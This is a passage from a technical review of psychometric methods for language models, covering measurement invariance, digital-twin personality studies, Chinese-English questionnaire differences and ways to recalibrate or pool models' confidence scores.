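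Verbosity did best, but self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote. The responsiveness results show a risk in using AI judges as the only check. The judges' ratings alone would have made that scale look fairly valid (0.53), but people's ratings of the same models gave it little support (0.18). The difference was significant (p = 0.04), though only in a single test without correction.

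### Digital twins

Some researchers compare digital twins, which are language models that receive a real person's details and answer as that person would. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) had four models fill in the 44-item Big Five Inventory, using data from a survey of 2,058 Americans. All four received the same descriptions, so differences between their answers can't come from simulating different people.

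Zhang and Ma tested invariance with networks instead of factor models. Each item is a point, and a link between two items shows how strongly they are related after allowing for all the others. Configural invariance holds if the items form the same groups in both networks. An item's network loading is the total strength of its links within its group, and metric invariance holds if these loadings match. To see how large a difference chance would produce, they shuffled which sets of answers went into each network.

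When the models received only demographic details, between 16 and 22 of the 44 items had significantly different loadings, depending on which two models were compared. This means that up to half the items were related differently to the underlying factors when two models answered as the same people.

The differences from real people were larger. The table gives the number of items whose loadings differed, out of those left after the analysis removed items that did not fit a stable group.

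| Model | Demographic details only | Full description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 27 of 44 | 35 of 44 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27 of 44 | 29 of 44 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 27 of 43 | 27 of 43 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 20 of 35 | 32 of 41 |

The full description, which included the person's answers to other psychological questionnaires, made the twins better at predicting individual answers but did not make the relationships between items more like those in the human data. Small differences also become statistically significant in samples this large, and some of the loadings flagged as different from people's differed by only about 0.07. On a second questionnaire, with 702 people, fewer than half the items differed from the human data, which may partly reflect the smaller sample.

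The study did not test intercepts, so it can't show whether average scores are comparable. Zhang and Ma are only partly right to argue that such a test would fail almost automatically because twins' answers vary less than people's. Scalar invariance allows one group to vary less on the trait itself, and fails only if the ratings depend on the trait differently in the two groups.

### The same items in Chinese and English

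In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Sha, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires in both languages, five times each. The 157 items covered personality, moral views and attitudes to inequality. In Chinese, the models tended to score higher on loyalty, authority and purity, and lower on fairness and agreeableness. A few items accounted for much of the change, and those items differed from model to model.

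The researchers compared each item's ratings in the two languages, but they do not call the differences DIF because they did not match the answers on an underlying trait. If every loyalty item scored half a point higher in Chinese, the models might just express more loyalty in that language. Nine models would be too few for a good test of DIF, even with five runs each.

Unanswered items also complicate the comparison. The prompt let models reply "N/A" if a statement had no stable meaning for an AI, and 17.2% of items remained unanswered in English, compared with 9.5% in Chinese. For Kimi-K2, the figures were 34.1% and 6.5%. Each trait score averages only the items a model answered, so a model's English and Chinese scores may be based on different items. The program also asked up to five times before recording an item as unanswered, so some ratings come from models that had at first declined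 to give one.

### Should AI models take human tests?

Sühr and colleagues argue in *Position* that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop new tests for it. They compare using human tests to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Test makers choose and score items using data from a particular population, which does not include language models. Personality may not carry over to models either, because psychologists define it by how people differ in thinking, feeling and behaving.

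They also object that comparisons of average scores can hardly fail to find a personality. Researchers conclude that a model has a human-like personality if its scores resemble people's, and a different personality if they don't. They accept that human tests can offer insight into what models can do, but reject treating the scores as measurements of human traits without new evidence.

In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) proposes keeping psychological instruments but matching the evidence required to the claim. A researcher who uses a model to code text mainly has to show that it codes accurately. A researcher who describes a model's own tendencies should rewrite the items to remove wording that only suits humans, tie them to observable output, and check their reliability, structure and relation to other measures. Comparing scores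 directly between people and models requires at least scalar invariance, or equal thresholds for ordered categories. For comparisons between models, Lin says only that invariance "may need to be established", which seems too lenient when the claim is that one model has more of a trait than another.

The two sides mostly agree on what evidence is needed to claim that a model has a trait. They differ mainly on whether it is sensible to start with a test designed for humans. Contreras's results suggest that the starting point matters less than either side might hope, because a questionnaire about language models' own habits still failed to predict their behaviour. Some uses don't depend on this dispute. For example, a developer could use any questionnaire to predict how often different models refuse harmless requests, as long as equal scores corresponded to equal refusal rates in every model.

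## What to do when scores are not comparable

Nobody should treat scores as interchangeable when they fail a test of comparability, but the scores may still be useful. The first option in the table gives up all comparison between contexts, and the later options are attempts to restore it. "Marked answers" are answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

| Option | Data it needs | What it restores | What it can't do |
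|---|---|---|---|
| Report each context separately | Marked answers in each context | Accurate figures and a suitable cutoff for each context | Give a score the same meaning everywhere |
| Compare rankings within each context | Marked answers to check the ranking and choose a cutoff | A way to pick out the most doubtful answers | Compare answers from different contexts |
| Recalibrate each context | Dozens to hundreds of marked answers per context | Equal accuracy at equal corrected scores | Separate answers with tied scores |
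| Combine a context's data with data from related contexts (a hierarchical model) | A few marked answers in the new context and many elsewhere | Usable estimates for small contexts | Protect a context that is truly unusual |
| Require calibration in many overlapping groups (multicalibration) | Thousands of marked answers, sorted into groups | Equal accuracy at equal corrected scores in every chosen group | Correct errors in groups nobody has defined |
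| Have every context rate the same fixed examples (anchoring vignettes) | Ratings of the examples, but no marked answers | A common scale for certainty, under strong assumptions | Show how often answers are right |

### Separate cutoffs and rankings

In the earlier example with 100 answers per score, model A was right 70%, 82% and 94% of the time when it stated confidences of 70%, 80% and 95%. Model B was right 55%, 68% and 85% of the time at the same scores. A developer who accepts answers at a given score only if at least 80% of them are right would need a cutoff of 80% for A and 95% for B.

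If the developer pools the two models' answers before choosing a cutoff, accuracy is 75% at a score of 80 and 89.5% at 95, so the cutoff becomes 95 for both models. This discards the 100 answers that model A scored at 80, of which 82% are right. Separate cutoffs accept 300 answers with 39 errors, while the pooled cutoff accepts 200 answers with 21 errors.

However, the evidence for A's lower cutoff is limited. With 82 right out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 73% to 88%. The developer should check the cutoff on new answers.

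Some systems need confidence scores only to rank one model's answers. A cascade gives each task to a small, cheap model first and passes it to a larger one if the small model's confidence is low. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested three cascades on 2,100 decisions about whether students' explanations of maths problems met a marking criterion. For each small model, Burleigh tried every cutoff from 0.01 to 0.99 to find the cheapest one that kept agreement with human markers within 0.02 of the large model's. Burleigh measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

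| Small model | Cutoff | Share passed on | Kappa of cascade | Kappa of large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 7% | 0.802 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.80 | 47% | 0.763 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.99 | 13% | 0.783 | 0.810 |

This procedure depends only on the order of the scores. If a model halved all its scores, the best cutoff would halve too, and the same decisions would go to the larger model. A shared cutoff of 0.80 would probably have sent almost none of Gemini's decisions to the larger model, because Gemini's confidence averaged 0.98 even on decisions on which the human markers disagreed.

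Ranking didn't make Gemini's scores usable either. The model used only three distinct values, and no cutoff met the 0.02 target. A cutoff chosen by rank also doesn't guarantee any particular error rate on new material. If the tasks get harder, the same cutoff may let more mistakes through.

### Recalibrating each context

Recalibration replaces each score with an estimate of how often answers with that score are right. Platt scaling does this with the same kind of line as the logistic regression test, fitted to one context at a time:

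p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bL)),

where L is the logit of stated confidence. For model B, the best fit has a = −0.35 and b = 0.72. It turns 70% into 57%, 80% into 66% and 95% into 86%, close to the actual accuracies of 55%, 68% and 85%.

Isotonic regression replaces the straight line with a weaker assumption, that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. If 40 of 50 answers are right at 90% confidence and 38 of 50 at 95%, accuracy has fallen, so the method merges the two scores and gives both 78%. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) applies both methods, along with temperature scaling and beta calibration, to the stated confidence of Llama 3.3 70B. Temperature scaling uses a single adjustable number to stretch or compress all the scores, while beta calibration adjusts the two ends of the scale separately. All four methods leave the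 model's answers unchanged.

Recalibration replaces each score with the accuracy observed at that score, so the developer can use a single cutoff of 80% for both A and B. This cutoff accepts the same 300 answers as the separate cutoffs did. The developer can also pool the scores or compare one model's answer with the other's.

Flexible methods need more data. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compared a straight-line correction with a neural network for scores that an AI judge gives to other models' answers. The judge was simulated, and its scores had a curved distortion that no straight line could remove. With 100 examples for fitting, the two methods had similar errors on individual answers, and the straight line reproduced the spread of the reference scores better. With 1,500 examples, the network's average error was 0.320 points on a five-point scale, compared with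 0.359 for the line. For the same reason, Platt scaling is probably a safer choice than a more flexible method for a context with only 100 marked answers.

No correction can add information that the scores lack. If a model marks every answer "90%", recalibration can only change every score to the same new number. Morandi suggests investigating the judge's prompt instead of correcting its scores when the fitted slope is likely to be below about 0.3, because the scores then barely follow quality.

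A correction can also hide differences between inputs within the same context. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that a correction based on the input's content outperformed isotonic regression by the most where calibration errors varied most between inputs. This variation increased with model size in several model families, so larger models may need finer corrections.

*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that Llama 3 stayed calibrated only in English. It describes a confidence score built from internal layers chosen separately for each language. Computing this score requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial systems don't have.

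### When confidence chooses between models

Uncorrected scores can cause the most harm when a system asks several models and keeps the most confident answer. If A gives its answer 70% and B gives a different answer 80%, the system keeps B's, although A is right 70% of the time when it gives 70% and B is right only 68% of the time when it gives 80%. If both give 80%, the scores tie even though A's accuracy at that score is 14 points higher.

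Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, found that one model can dominate an ensemble when nobody normalises the token probabilities, which differ widely between models. On a set of reading questions, the average log probability per token was −0.067 for Gemma 3 1B and −0.121 for Llama 3.1 8B, equivalent to typical token probabilities of about 94% and 89%. But Gemma got only 52% of the questions right, while Llama got 77%.

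One remedy is to subtract each model's average confidence and divide by its standard deviation. This puts the scores in the same range without any marked answers, but it also removes the difference in average quality, so the system picks weak models about as often as strong ones. In a German-to-French translation test of this method, an ensemble of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.710 on a measure of quality across all possible rates of passing sentences to a larger model. Adding the much weaker FLAN-T5-Large lowered this to 0.676, below the 0.703 expected from using Llama alone and passing on sentences at random.

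Recalibrating each model against marked answers preserves the difference in quality between models, but it doesn't guarantee that a combined score will be calibrated. If two models each give the same answer 80% confidence, and their evidence is independent, the odds that it is right rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, for a combined confidence of 94%. That figure is usually too high because models often make the same mistakes.

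Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, studied pairs of models that had read each other's reasoning. They recalibrated each model and then multiplied the combined log odds by a discount w, chosen on separate data. The best w was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. With w at 0.65, two scores of 80% combine to 86%. For stated confidence, the discount lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of their main method from 0.112 to 0.063.

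### Borrowing data from other contexts

A new subject may have too few marked answers for its own correction. Suppose 14 of 20 answers are right at a stated 95%, which is 70%, while the average at that score in established subjects is 88%. A hierarchical model treats the subjects as related and moves each estimate towards the average, a step called shrinkage. If the average has the weight of 40 answers, the new estimate is

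(14 + 0.88 × 40) / (20 + 40) = 82%.

With 140 right out of 200, the estimate would move only from 70% to 73%, because the subject's own data would count for much more.

The weight of the average depends on how much the subjects differ. *PEBS* (2026), which applies the method to human raters, gives the share of the estimate that should come from a context's own data as

ω = τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance between contexts and V is the sampling variance of the context's own estimate. In the example, a weight of 40 answers is right if accuracy at a stated 95% varies between subjects with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If it varied by 10 points, the average would count for only about 10 answers and the estimate would be 76%. A developer who requires 80% accuracy would accept the answers in the first case and reject them in the second. Estimating τ² requires a reasonable number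 of established subjects, since three or four reveal little about how much subjects vary.

The 82% estimate is itself uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 71% to 91%. Shrinkage reduces the average error over many subjects, but it makes this estimate worse if the new subject really is unusually hard and its true accuracy is 70%.

Sharing data works best between similar contexts. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) shares counts of right answers between the subdomains of one domain, but not between domains.

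*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to stated confidence. The researchers grouped questions and answers by meaning and first corrected each group separately, with about 50 answers per confidence bin. This was unreliable for small groups, so a second version began with a hierarchical logistic regression that shares data between groups. Across five benchmarks, their methods improved calibration within groups by around 10–40%. They also improved performance by up to 30% when the system could decline to answer.

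### Calibration in overlapping groups

Separate corrections become awkward when groups overlap. A question about medical regulation belongs to both medicine and law, and the two corrections may disagree. Multicalibration requires one corrected score to be calibrated in every group on a list. If f is the corrected score, then for every group g and every score v,

P(Y = 1 | f = v, g) = v.

This gives predictive invariance across all the listed groups, because a corrected 80% means 80% in each of them.

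*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, by Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018), introduced the idea as a protection against discrimination. The usual algorithm finds the combination of group and score that contributes most to the total squared error, and replaces that score with the group's actual accuracy. Correcting one group can introduce errors in an overlapping group, so the algorithm repeats these steps until all the remaining errors are small.

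What counts as "small" depends on the size of the group. The standard definition allows the average squared gap between score and accuracy to be as large as α divided by the group's share of the data. If α is 0.001, the typical gap can be about 3 percentage points for the whole dataset, 10 for a group with a tenth of the answers and 32 for a group with a hundredth. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare subjects and languages.

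Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied multicalibration to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. They formed groups by clustering similar prompts or by having a model answer yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a prompt involves mathematics. The scores were the relative probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False" when a model judged an answer, so the results may not apply to stated confidence.

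Most of the improvement came from ordinary recalibration. Across 16 subjects, the average squared calibration error was 0.091 before correction and 0.027 after one Platt-style correction for all subjects. The best multicalibration method reduced it to 0.023. The original multicalibration algorithm overfitted small groups, and its mean squared error on MMLU was 0.252, worse than the 0.228 from the single correction.

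In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) improved the method's results by adding groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty. They also used True/False token scores, from Qwen3 8B. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) on new answers.

| Benchmark | No correction | One correction for all answers | Corrected by topic | Corrected by topic and reasoning |
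|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | 0.382 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.109 |

The single correction looks less impressive when compared with giving every answer the same score. Qwen got 83% of the MMLU questions right, so assigning 83% to every answer would have a Brier score of 0.139. On MMLU-Pro, the same approach would score 0.186. The original scores therefore carried almost no usable information on these two benchmarks after their overconfidence was removed, and most of the information in the final scores came from the groups.

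Correcting scores by topic alone can miss differences within a topic. Among 87 computer security answers with corrected scores of 70–80%, average confidence was 76% and accuracy was 75%. In 34 of these cases, the reasoning included several plausible answers, and only half of the final answers were right. Accuracy on the other 53 was 91%. These samples are small, but correcting scores for groups based on reasoning improved the Brier score on all four benchmarks.

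Multicalibration needs marked answers that resemble the ones it will be applied to. Fedorova and colleagues found that each corrected predictor performed best on its own benchmark, although those that used reasoning groups transferred fairly well. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people who work at Meta, gives three reasons why companies have made little use of the method: practitioners struggle to specify the groups, existing algorithms don't scale well, and the correction can harm other measures of performance.

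### Anchoring vignettes

All the corrections so far depend on whether answers are right or wrong, so none of them can show whether two models express the same certainty in the same way. Survey researchers have a method for this kind of problem. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. They also asked them to rate vignettes, which were short descriptions of imaginary people with different amounts of influence. Chinese respondents reported having more say than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed when the researchers compared each person's answer with that person's own ratings of the vignettes.

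With stated confidence, the vignettes could be fixed questions and answers that every model rates. If model E gives three vignettes 70%, 85% and 95%, and model F gives them 60%, 75% and 90%, then E's 85% corresponds to F's 75%. Comparing the ratings this way could reveal a shift that affects every way of asking for confidence. Factor models can't detect such a shift.

The method rests on two assumptions. The first is response consistency, which means that respondents use the scale the same way when rating the vignettes as when rating themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results make this doubtful for language models, because presenting an answer as the model's own raised confidence much more in some models than in others. Vignettes about someone else's answers would not detect that difference.

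The second assumption, vignette equivalence, is that every respondent understands the vignettes in the same way. A trivia answer violates this assumption if one model knows the fact and another doesn't. A vignette that states the odds, such as a draw from a bag with 75 red balls out of 100, avoids this problem, but a model can simply copy the odds as its confidence score.

None of the confidence studies described so far used vignettes to put models on a common scale, so for now vignettes are an untested proposal for language models. Kim and Kang's experiment came closest because it had models rate supplied answers, but it was designed to test whether confidence responded to correctness.

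### Whether a failed test forbids comparison

Many psychometricians treat measurement invariance, or at least partial invariance, as a condition for comparing group averages. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) reject this in *Why Full, Partial, or Approximate Measurement Invariance Are Not a Prerequisite for Meaningful and Valid Group Comparisons*. They argue that when items differ between groups, the difference between the groups can be defined in several ways, and statistics alone can't determine which is right. Partial invariance is one such choice, because it allows some items to be excluded from the comparison of averages.

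In the earlier example, F's average was 10 points higher than E's on three scores and equal on the fourth, so the difference in certainty was 10 points or 0, depending on the anchor. On Robitzsch and Lüdtke's view, a researcher could also report the average of the four differences, 7.5 points, as the difference over these four ways of asking. That is a legitimate description of the models' output, but it would be misleading to present it as a difference in certainty without a reason to weight the four scores equally.

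*Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2021) concerns surveys of values in many countries. It argues that scales with fixed ends produce failures of invariance for mathematical reasons. When a country's average is near the top of the scale, answers have little room to vary and correlations between items change, even if people understand the questions in the same way. The paper also argues that non-invariance does little harm in practice, because country averages still relate to other variables as theory predicts.

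Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply in *Why Measurement Invariance Is Important in Comparative Research* that statistical models for ordered categories can deal with the ends of the scale. They add that correlations with outside variables don't rule out measurement bias.

Welzel and colleagues' first argument applies well to confidence scores, which often bunch just below 100%. A linear factor model may then show unequal slopes for two AI models that express certainty in the same way. The test is still worth running, but with a threshold model, as Meuleman and colleagues recommend.

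Their second argument is much weaker here. Three models could have accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70% and average confidences of 80%, 85% and 90%. Confidence would correlate perfectly with accuracy across the models, yet they would be overconfident by 30, 25 and 20 points. Pooling their scores would hide those differences, and the answers accepted at a shared cutoff could have very different error rates from model to model. The correlation could also arise without any difference in certainty if developers had trained their more accurate models to sound more confident.

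Researchers who study values have no correct answers to check against, so they have to argue about which indirect evidence counts. A developer who pools confidence scores can usually check accuracy directly by marking a sample of answers from each context. If equal scores go with equal accuracy, failing a test of measurement invariance is no reason to stop pooling them for a cutoff. If accuracy differs between contexts at the same score, passing that test or finding a high correlation does not make the pooled cutoff safe. Marking answers doesn't settle whether one model is more certain than another, and on that question Meuleman and colleagues' position is more convincing.
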